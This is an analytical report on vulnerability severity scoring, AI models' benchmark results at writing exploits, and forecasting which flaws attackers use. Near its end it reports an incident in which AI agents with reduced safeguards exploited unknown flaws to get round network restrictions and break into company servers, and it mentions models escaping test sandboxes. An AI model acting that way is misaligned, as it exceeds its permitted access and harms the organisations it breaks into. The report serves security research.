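FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out version 4.0, which uses labels meant to show which metrics a score leaves out. A score that uses only base metrics should be labeled CVSS-B. Adding threat metrics, which replaced the temporal ones, makes it CVSS-BT, adding environmental metrics makes it CVSS-BE, and adding both makes it CVSS-BTE. If nobody enters any threat information, the calculation treats the flaw as one that attackers are already using.

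Version 4.0 also replaced the formula. FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare examples from them. It used the comparisons to rank the sets and give each a score, with small adjustments for differences within a set. Analysts also now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, instead of answering the old question about scope. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions such as precise timing that make an attack succeed only some of the time.

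Two of the additions are directly relevant to catastrophe. "Automatable" records whether an attacker can reliably automate an attack across many targets. "Value density" records how much an attacker gains from each successful attack, which FIRST illustrates by contrasting one person's email program with a central email server. Both metrics are supplemental, meaning they are optional and have no effect on the score. A flaw that could spread by itself from server to server can therefore have the same version 4.0 score as one that an attacker must adapt by hand to each victim.

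### Reach, attackers and chains

In both versions, FIRST places the number of affected customers, the money lost in a breach and threats to life or property outside the scope of CVSS. Version 4.0 makes a partial exception for life by letting a company raise its own score where an attack might injure people. Ferry's flaw scores 9.8 whether Ferry runs on 12 servers or 12 million. Heartbleed's score of 7.5 likewise doesn't reflect the large share of the web's secure servers that used OpenSSL. Version 2 had an optional metric, "Target Distribution", which *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, a US government guide, lists among the environmental metrics. It measured the share of a single organization's systems that were vulnerable, so it would not have captured worldwide reach either.

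A base score partly reflects how many people could attack a flaw, so a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet scores higher than one that requires physical access to the machine. The score does not depend on how likely anyone is to attack. Determining whether attackers prefer high-scoring flaws requires data on actual attacks.

Scores for single flaws also don't measure what attackers can do by combining flaws. Suppose one flaw in Ferry gives a stranger the limited access of an ordinary customer, which causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity and scores 6.5. A second flaw lets any customer take complete control of the server and scores 8.8 because the attacker needs an account. Together they let a stranger take complete control, just as the 9.8 flaw does. A company that rushes to fix only critical flaws would leave both open.

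A single score can also overstate the danger of a bug that attackers must chain with others. Mozilla explains that one high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over that process generally needs a second flaw to escape from it, and often more to defeat the operating system's defenses. Several of the bugs that Mythos Preview found in Firefox were sandbox escapes, which are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed process.

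### How far human scorers disagree

CVSS is supposed to give the same result whoever does the scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an online survey of 196 people who use the system. The participants disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for common types of flaw such as the out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory.

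A disagreement about one metric can change a flaw's severity rating. If an analyst decided that an attacker had to be on the same local network to exploit a flaw like Heartbleed, its score would drop from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium). Deciding that a victim had to take some action would have the same effect. An analyst who thought the damage crossed a security boundary would score it 8.6.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Most individual ratings could still have stayed the same. The researchers had planned to give each participant four flaws, and if each rating had an independent one-in-four chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one.

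Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and metrics on which they expected disagreement, so scorers may agree more often about an average vulnerability. But the researchers also avoided metrics that depend heavily on how a company has installed a product, which are another source of disagreement. They found that the disagreement had more to do with the metrics than with the scorers' experience. Of the participants, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful.

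An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, summarized by Wunder and colleagues, compared people's CVSS version 2 scores with those in the NVD. The grades differed in 38% of cases. The NVD's analysts can also be wrong, so this figure measures disagreement rather than the participants' error rate. Any comparison between an AI model's ratings and a person's should allow for this much disagreement among people.

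### Claude's ratings against two sets of reviewers

By late May, outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had reviewed 1,752 of the open-source findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real vulnerabilities and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Of the other 658 (37.6%), they judged that 165 were not valid vulnerabilities and 493 were real but less severe than Claude had rated them. They agreed with Claude's high or critical rating for 69% of the real vulnerabilities.

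Reviewers' lower ratings do not prove that Claude exaggerates severity, because Anthropic's sample contained only findings that Claude had already rated high or critical. Reviewers could lower a finding out of those two grades but could not raise one into them. Whenever two raters disagree somewhat, the flaws that one rates highest will tend to look less severe to the other. Suppose two equally good reviewers rate the same 1,000 flaws, each calls 300 of them high, and they agree on 200 of these. Each would confirm only 67% of the other's high ratings.

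In September, Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers, using entries in Anthropic's public ledger that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity concluded that Claude overestimates severity.

This is better evidence of exaggeration, because the maintainers could raise Claude's ratings as well as lower them. But the sample was still heavily selected. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings in Garrity's sample high or critical, compared with only 27% of all its open-source findings as of May. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, and a finding gets a maintainer's rating only once a maintainer has dealt with it. The sample therefore contained very few medium or low ratings that maintainers might have raised, so the 40-percentage-point gap probably overstates Claude's general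 tendency to exaggerate severity.

Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore agreed with between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The upper figure (51.3/91.5) assumes that Claude had also rated high or critical every flaw that maintainers did. The lower figure assumes that maintainers rated high or critical all of the 8.5% that Claude had rated lower. The comparable figure for the outside reviewers is 69%, which excludes flaws they thought did not exist, since maintainers would be unlikely to rate such flaws. Maintainers appear to have been stricter than the reviewers, although the two groups looked at different flaws.

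The cause is hard to identify because the ledger omits the CVSS metrics behind each rating. Garrity suspects that Claude made generic judgments and would do better with instructions from a scoring expert. Maintainers also know how people use their software, and may know that attackers can rarely reach the flawed code. But they also have reasons to prefer a low rating, since a severe flaw means urgent work and some embarrassment. Claude does not rate everything as severe. In the OSS Scanner report on curl, 44 of the 45 findings had a low rating.

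Anthropic's totals mix severity ratings from different sources. By May, it had reported 530 bugs rated high or critical. It used reviewers' or maintainers' ratings where it had them, and Claude's ratings for bugs it had sent without review. These unreviewed bugs accounted for 175 of the 530, so as much as a third of the total depended on Claude's judgment alone.

Anthropic also applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them, about 17% of the 23,019 candidates, would prove to be high or critical. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, and it leaves out any severe flaws that Claude underrated. If outside reviewers were too lenient and the lowest rate of agreement from Garrity's sample applied instead, roughly 2,600 severe vulnerabilities would remain, which would still justify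 the word "many" in the second premise.

### Why Mozilla rates the crash

Mozilla rates Firefox bugs by its own criteria instead of CVSS. It rates a bug high if normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and the crash has certain symptoms, such as the program using memory it has already freed or reading or writing outside the memory it reserved. AddressSanitizer reports these symptoms automatically. An otherwise high bug gets a moderate rating if the victim has to take unusual and complicated steps. Bugs that are far from harming anyone, such as safe crashes, get a low rating.

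Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rated none critical, but some of the high bugs could be as dangerous as a critical one, because Mozilla makes no technical distinction between the two ratings. It reserves critical for bugs that somebody has publicly disclosed or that attackers are known to have used.

Mozilla assumes that attackers could exploit any bug with these symptoms if they tried hard enough, so it generally does not build an exploit to find out whether a bug is dangerous. This makes sense for a company that has to fix the bugs anyway. If Mozilla wrongly decided that a bug was harmless, it might leave users exposed, whereas an unnecessary fix takes only some programmers' time. Testing each bug would also take people away from finding and fixing others.

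The same rule makes the ratings less useful for estimating danger. Mozilla treats the 180 high-severity bugs as exploitable, but nobody knows how many an attacker could actually use. Comparing Mozilla's 66% with other companies' ratings is also unreliable. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and rated 400 of them (20%) high or critical. Firefox may have worse bugs than Cloudflare's systems, but the two companies may also differ in what they count as a bug and how they rate it.

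### Google's comparison by consequence

Researchers can also compare flaws by what an attacker could do with them, instead of by severity grade. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably discovered with other published flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that 50% of the likely AI-found flaws led to remote code execution, where an attacker can run commands on a machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of the others.

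Google also grades vulnerabilities by its own measure of risk, separate from CVSS. It rated 39% of the likely AI-found flaws low and 58% medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so in this data the likely AI-found flaws were more often rated medium instead of low, but no more often rated above medium.

Google thinks the difference largely reflects how researchers use AI, and does not conclude that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws. Researchers point AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of running broad scans, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026).

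The choice of which software to search could produce the entire gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of the flaws in internet-facing servers allow remote code execution, compared with a tenth of those in other software, regardless of who finds them. If AI searches only these servers, 50% of its finds will allow remote code execution. If 40% of everyone else's finds are in these servers and the rest are in other software, the share for their finds will be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

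A flaw that gives a stranger control of an important server is dangerous regardless of why somebody looked there, so Google's explanation does not make the flaws less serious. But it would be a mistake to apply the 50% to the tens of thousands of candidates from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, because those targets were chosen differently. The public data is also incomplete, because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. If companies are more willing to credit AI with impressive discoveries than with dull ones, the 50% is too high even for AI-found flaws in similar software.

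### What a rating adds to a count

curl's releases in 2026 are a good example of why ratings are worth having. By count, June's 18 fixes and October's 22 look much alike, but only October's included a high-severity flaw. A user who could install only one of the two updates immediately would have had good reason to choose October's.

A rating would be less helpful for Ferry. The finding includes a file that crashes the server. An analyst who scores only the crash will rate the finding 7.5, while one who assumes an attacker could turn the crash into control of the server will rate it 9.8. FIRST asks analysts to consider a reasonable worst case, but to include only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. When the only evidence is a crash, those instructions can lead to different scores, and the surest way to decide between them is to try to write the exploit.

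## Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit

The third premise of the inference is that many vulnerabilities can be turned into exploits reliable enough to use against real, defended targets. The best evidence comes from tests in which researchers give an AI model a known flaw and check whether it can write a working exploit. Recent models do well on these tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger and more varied set. OpenAI's previous best model for security work, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 30.3%. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards.

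Finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, improved at finding vulnerabilities but is "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, also did substantially better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, according to Anthropic. Ranking these models by the number of flaws they found could therefore miss much of the difference between them.

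Anthropic still keeps cybersecurity safeguards on the version it offers to the public, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But nobody can restrict an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download and run it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) tested one such model, GLM 5.3, on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits were "one-click", meaning they needed only one click from the victim.

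### From a crash to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the route from a crash like Ferry's to a working exploit as a ladder. The attacker's input first has to reach the flawed code and then make the program misbehave. Next, the attacker turns the misbehavior into a "primitive", a repeatable ability to do one thing the program should prevent, such as reading a chosen piece of memory. With enough primitives, the attacker can redirect the program (a control-flow hijack) and make it run the attacker's own code.

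To take over Ferry's server, an attacker has to control what the surplus characters overwrite and know where the important things in memory are. Many flaws don't allow this. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate. The flaw let a malicious customer write into the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues say it would be easy to crash the host this way, but the model could not produce a working exploit.

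Software makers also add mitigations, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. One common mitigation moves a program's code and data to unpredictable addresses, so an attacker first has to find them. Another puts a secret value in memory next to data an attacker would want to overwrite, and stops the program if the value changes. Ferry's attacker might then only be able to crash the program.

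Escaping a sandbox usually takes a second flaw, so attackers chain vulnerabilities together. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In AI testing, "sandbox escape" can also refer to a model breaking out of its test environment, which is what Kovacs means in reporting fewer sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's tests.

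Exploit chains become less reliable as they get longer. If each of four steps works 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole chain works about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A failed attempt may crash the program and alert its owner, and the attacker may not get another try. An exploit that works on the third try in a laboratory can therefore be nearly useless against a bank that monitors its systems closely.

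### Forty-one flaws in V8

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws that Google has already fixed in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and much server software. For each flaw, the model gets V8's source code, a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. It then has 300 turns, and in each one it reasons and takes one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley kept V8's standard defenses on, including a sandbox around the memory that holds a web page's data.

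Software checks 16 capabilities, without a human or AI judge. For instance, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader hides a random number there that the exploit must return. The exploit must pass three rounds with memory arranged differently each time, which ruled out 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address.

The table groups the capabilities by stage. It shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs of the main test.

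| Stage | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Builds primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Builds primitives that reach outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but at the last stage it succeeded on 18 and GPT-5.5 on none. Counting only triggered flaws would therefore understate the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5 did run its own code by exploiting one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's coding tool, but no other public model did so in any version of the test.

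Anthropic often reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, rather than the 18 it exploited in the main test. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reach the higher figure by including successes from a second version of the test, in which the model received reminders when it got stuck or stopped early. It exploited 16 flaws in that version, including three it had not exploited in the main test. Both totals count a flaw as exploited if at least one of several runs succeeded. For the 18 flaws exploited in the main test, the median was two successful runs out of three.

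The exploits were also cheap to produce. A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so the 123 runs of the main test cost about $25,000, or $1,400 per exploited flaw, including failed runs. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. At those prices, an attacker seeking V8 exploits could afford many failed runs.

For a flaw from 2023, the published human-written exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that one of the benchmark's two creators and the author of an earlier exploit had privately discussed and rejected as too complex.

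Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to controlling a whole browser tab. To take over the computer, an attacker would normally still have to get out of the browser's outer sandbox, which ExploitBench does not include.

OpenAI's 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to compare with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41, or 44%, because a percentage could be the share of flaws exploited or the share of capabilities shown. A model that often stops just short of running its own code would score much higher by the second measure. The difference hardly matters for a score of 100%, since a model that showed every capability would also have run its own code on every flaw.

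### How crash counts hid a jump in ability

Anthropic's tests show the same pattern. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software. The models get one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters the code. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (a complete control-flow hijack).

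Claude Opus 4.6 produced 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little more than twice as many. But Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 only once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview achieved ten complete hijacks. Those ten were in fully patched software, so the model had found flaws that had not been fixed. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low rate, and a slightly different set of projects might have given five or 20, but that kind of variation would less easily explain the difference between ten and none.

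The difference was larger in Firefox. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had already found in the browser and asked it for exploits that could read and write a file on the victim's computer. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than exploiting them and that this gave defenders an advantage, but warned that the advantage probably would not last very long.

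A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which wrote working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of a register, a small store for values the processor is working on. Control of a register is often a step toward a hijack. Mythos Preview found about ten times as many bugs in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had, but it wrote working exploits about 90 times as often.

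The 181 figure counts successful attempts, many of which must have exploited the same flaws, because Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports in all. The exploits would also have failed against an ordinary copy of Firefox. Ben Asher and colleagues had removed some of the browser's defenses, most importantly its sandbox, and called the two earlier exploits "crude" for this reason. Mythos Preview was presumably tested on a similarly weakened browser. The test is therefore good evidence of a jump in skill between the two models, but a poor measure of how many Firefox users an attacker could have harmed.

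Older benchmarks also hid this jump because, as Epoch AI points out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. The gap became clear once researchers had harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defenses

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software. It contains 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Within two hours, it must run code with privileges it should not have and prove it by retrieving a secret "flag" from the target. An AI judge then decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

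Wang and colleagues ran the main test with the standard mitigations off, then turned them on and had each model retry the flaws it had exploited.

| Model | Flags captured by any route | Intended flaw exploited | Exploited with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

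The defenses stopped most of the exploits. Mythos Preview still exploited 45 flaws, which is 29% of its earlier successes and 5% of all 898 flaws. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 started from five lines of code that crashed only a version of V8 built for developers. It eventually ran its own code on the normal version, but could not do so with the defenses on.

These results also show that the number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, because old, unfixed flaws can become more dangerous while the total stays the same. Every model was given the same 898 flaws, but Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them and Mythos Preview exploited 157. With defenses on, the figures were zero and 45. In the invented calculation that began with 10,000 vulnerabilities, a fifth of the severe ones led to a working exploit and attackers ended up using 25. If a better model raised that fifth to two-fifths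 and nothing else changed, attackers would use 50, even though nobody had found a new flaw.

GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% also supports this. If OpenAI used the full set, the model exploited about 380 flaws, more than the 239 exploited by all the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments combined. OpenAI may have allowed more time or used different tools, which can change the results a lot. With six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the two-hour mark, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

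A low score does not always mean a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Some flaws may also be impossible to exploit, and many have no known exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown.

Applying any of these percentages to the 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard would be a mistake, because ExploitGym contains only confirmed flaws and its ordinary programs are mainly written in C and C++, where memory errors are common. In V8, the models also did better on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by automated testing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the human-reported flaws being more severe and having a clearer impact. A large total from automated scans could therefore contain a smaller share of exploitable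 flaws than a short list from human experts.

### Counting stolen dollars

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give equal weight to every flaw, whatever an attacker could gain from it. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with the research training program MATS, instead measures success in money. It uses smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. The model must find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals funds from a simulated copy.

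Cheng and colleagues ran a new version with 12 contracts whose real-world exploits became public after January 1, 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Anthropic converted the stolen cryptocurrency into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts.

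A total in dollars is useful because it gives more weight to a flaw that exposes $10 million than to one that exposes $10,000. It also rises when a model takes more money through the same flaw, whereas a count of exploits would not. Real attackers exploited all of these contracts, so the flaws were usable.

But one rich contract can dominate the total. Suppose 11 contracts hold $1 million each and another holds $24 million. A model that exploits only the $24 million contract steals more than twice as much as a model that exploits the other 11, though the second model is probably better at hacking. The total also rises and falls with the price of cryptocurrency. And it leaves out everything that makes a theft harder in practice, such as selling a lot of a little-traded currency without driving down its price.

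Anthropic reports that the revenue its best models get from exploiting a set of 12 contracts has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. If that continued for a year, the total would grow about 145,000-fold, to $5 trillion. Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12, so the trend on this set must end soon. A new set would restart the trend, but the result would then depend partly on how much money the new contracts held.

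Money is also a poor measure of many other attacks. An exploit that shut down a hospital's computers might earn the attacker nothing and still kill people. SCONE-bench is useful for one kind of attack, in which the flawed program holds money that the attacker can take directly.

### When no solution is public

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, as are articles explaining how to exploit some of them, and this material may have been in a model's training data. Because the grader changes memory layouts, a model can't simply copy an old exploit, but it could still reuse the general approach. Lee and Brumley saw models recall techniques much as a human expert would, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorization.

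Astra's score seems to depend on the age of the flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, compared with 100% on the original. Part of the drop could be because Astra remembered the older flaws. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, or V8's defenses may have improved.

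In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude public solutions by building five test environments around flaws with no public advisory, exploit or fix. Some were real, still unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately, and one was an artificial variant of a protocol. The models could earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average attack scores in the five environments ranged from 0.19 to 0.60.

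The models still had some success when there was nothing to look up. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 across the environments and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.13, even though it scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. The scores include partial credit, so 0.60 does not mean that 60% of attacks succeeded. The study did not include a Mythos model, so it does not show how the models that are best at writing exploits would have done.

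Heldt and colleagues found a much higher success rate on 209 public flaws, with GPT-5.5 reproducing the effects of an attack on 201 of them. But these tasks were of a different kind and gave the models details of the crash. As the researchers note, the gap therefore doesn't show how much public solutions helped. A fairer test would take a model trained before the flaws were published and try it on them before and after publication, allowing web search only in the second round.

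The same study casts some doubt on patch counts. Heldt and colleagues also asked the models to repair the flaws, and repair scores were lower than attack scores in three of the five environments. In 92 of 524 tests during the repair work, a second exploit succeeded after the original one had stopped working. Many of those tests involved unfinished repairs, so the rate for finished patches may be lower. Still, if a maintainer checks a patch only against the exploit in the original report, the flaw may be counted as patched while a slightly different attack still works.

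### How closely the tests resemble attacks

In most of these tests, the researchers supply the flaw. This makes the tests easier than many real attacks, in which the attacker has to find a flaw first. The setup is realistic for n-days, however, because once a fix for open-source software is public, anyone can read the patch and use it to locate the flaw, as the models do in ExploitBench. Lee's results with GLM 5.3 involved fixes that were visible before most Firefox users could install them.

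The models can also find flaws on their own. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 by exploiting a flaw other than the one supplied. Sometimes a model found a more useful flaw nearby, and in rarer cases it gave up on the supplied flaw and searched the program for another. The main score excludes these successes, although it would matter little to a real victim which flaw the attacker used. Including them raises Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 210, which narrows the gap between them from 37 to 16.

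The missing defenses are a more serious problem. The 181 Firefox exploits and ExploitGym's 157 successes both come from weakened targets, so neither is a valid estimate of what works against ordinary users. ExploitBench and the second part of ExploitGym are better guides because they keep many standard defenses on. By those tests, models have only very recently become able to defeat such defenses. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on web applications behind firewalls, and none got past any of the defenses. Those models were weaker than the best in 2026, and the defenses were of a different type, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the pace of progress.

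AI companies also helped run the tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models look capable, and perhaps in making restricted access look necessary. It ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, then gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. It also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored the ExploitGym paper, though the academic authors designed the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues say that all models got identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. It is unclear how much this helped.

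Anthropic's ExploitGym runs also had only one AI judge, a Claude model, while the others had two from different companies. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to explain its lead over GPT-5.5 or the rise from Opus 4.6's 15. An OpenAI model has since scored higher on the same benchmarks, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's involvement explains the high scores.

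None of the benchmarks covers the last part of an attack. Lee and Brumley exclude weaponization, meaning giving the exploit a useful payload, hiding it from security software and keeping access afterward. They also test on one known version of V8, but an attacker may not know exactly what a victim is running. An exploit that passes all 16 checks could therefore still fail against a real target.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that these obstacles do not always stop a model. According to Heldt and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's account, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for solutions to a benchmark. They exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions, then broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had supplied those flaws or switched off the servers' defenses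 for a test. One incident cannot show how often such an attack would work, but it is direct evidence that AI agents can find and exploit new flaws in systems that companies depend on.

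## Predicting which vulnerabilities will be attacked

Attackers choose not to use most vulnerabilities, contrary to the fourth premise of the inference. Mosk's figure suggests that they use about 1% of recent CVEs, and Garrity (2026) reports a similar ratio in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its catalog of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every 100 CVEs published in those months.

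If the rate stayed at 1%, another 10,000 published flaws would mean about 100 more that attackers use. The 1% can't replace the "one in twenty" in the invented calculation given with the premises, because that fraction applied only to severe flaws with working exploits, and the 1% is a share of all CVEs, including minor flaws and ones nobody can exploit.

Other sources give higher figures. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) puts the exploited share at 2% to 7%. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports signs of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, roughly 5% of the 239,000 that had severity scores at the time. The estimates probably differ mainly in what they count as exploitation. A sensor may detect an attempt that has no chance of success, for instance because the target has already installed the fix.

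### Two catalogs of known attacks

A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is one that somebody has recorded as used in real attacks. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, started its KEV catalog in November 2021 to tell federal agencies what to fix first. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), staff update it by hand, usually only on working days, so a flaw first exploited on a weekend may appear two or three days late. The catalog had 1,814 entries in early December 2026 (0dayNews, *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*).

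VulnCheck's catalog draws on more sources. For the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026, 79 sources were the first to report an attack. Patchstack, a WordPress security firm, was first for 70 of the flaws, and CISA was first for 19.

VulnCheck also puts real vulnerable machines online to see what attackers do to them. It saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on these machines, but CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. VulnCheck sells this kind of data and benefits from making CISA's catalog look incomplete. Still, the attacks it recorded are direct evidence that attackers use flaws missing from the catalog.

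### How EPSS makes a forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a published CVE will be attacked in the next 30 days. The security firm Empirical Security builds the model, and FIRST, which also owns CVSS, publishes new scores every day.

The model learns from facts about each CVE and records of whether attackers tried to use it in the following 30 days. These facts include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions of it online and any public exploit code (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). The model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For version 3, the developers used 6.4 million observed exploit attempts (*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). They have published their general method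 but not the full data or code, so outsiders cannot see exactly why a flaw got its score.

If the scores are accurate, about five in every 100 CVEs with a score of 5% will be attacked within 30 days. Over a longer period, even a low score can add up to a substantial risk. In May 2025, Peter Mell of NIST, the US standards agency, and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already used it. Leaving aside an adjustment for incomplete periods, the calculation is:

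- LEV = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × … × (1 − latest score), with one score for each 30-day period

Six consecutive EPSS scores of 5% give a LEV probability of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and twelve give about 46%. This calculation assumes that the periods are independent, but attackers who have ignored a flaw for 11 months may well have no use for it. Any errors in the EPSS scores also carry over into LEV. LEV could help find flaws missing from the KEV catalogs, but it does not show which flaws attackers used.

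### Choosing among 3,700 critical flaws

A company that cannot fix everything needs a rule for choosing. Two measures show how well a rule works:

- Precision = attacked flaws that the rule selects ÷ all flaws that the rule selects
- Coverage = attacked flaws that the rule selects ÷ all attacked flaws

A company that fixed every CVE would have perfect coverage, but its precision would be only the share of all CVEs that attackers exploit. If it fixed only one flaw that attackers were certain to use, its precision would be high but its coverage would be close to zero.

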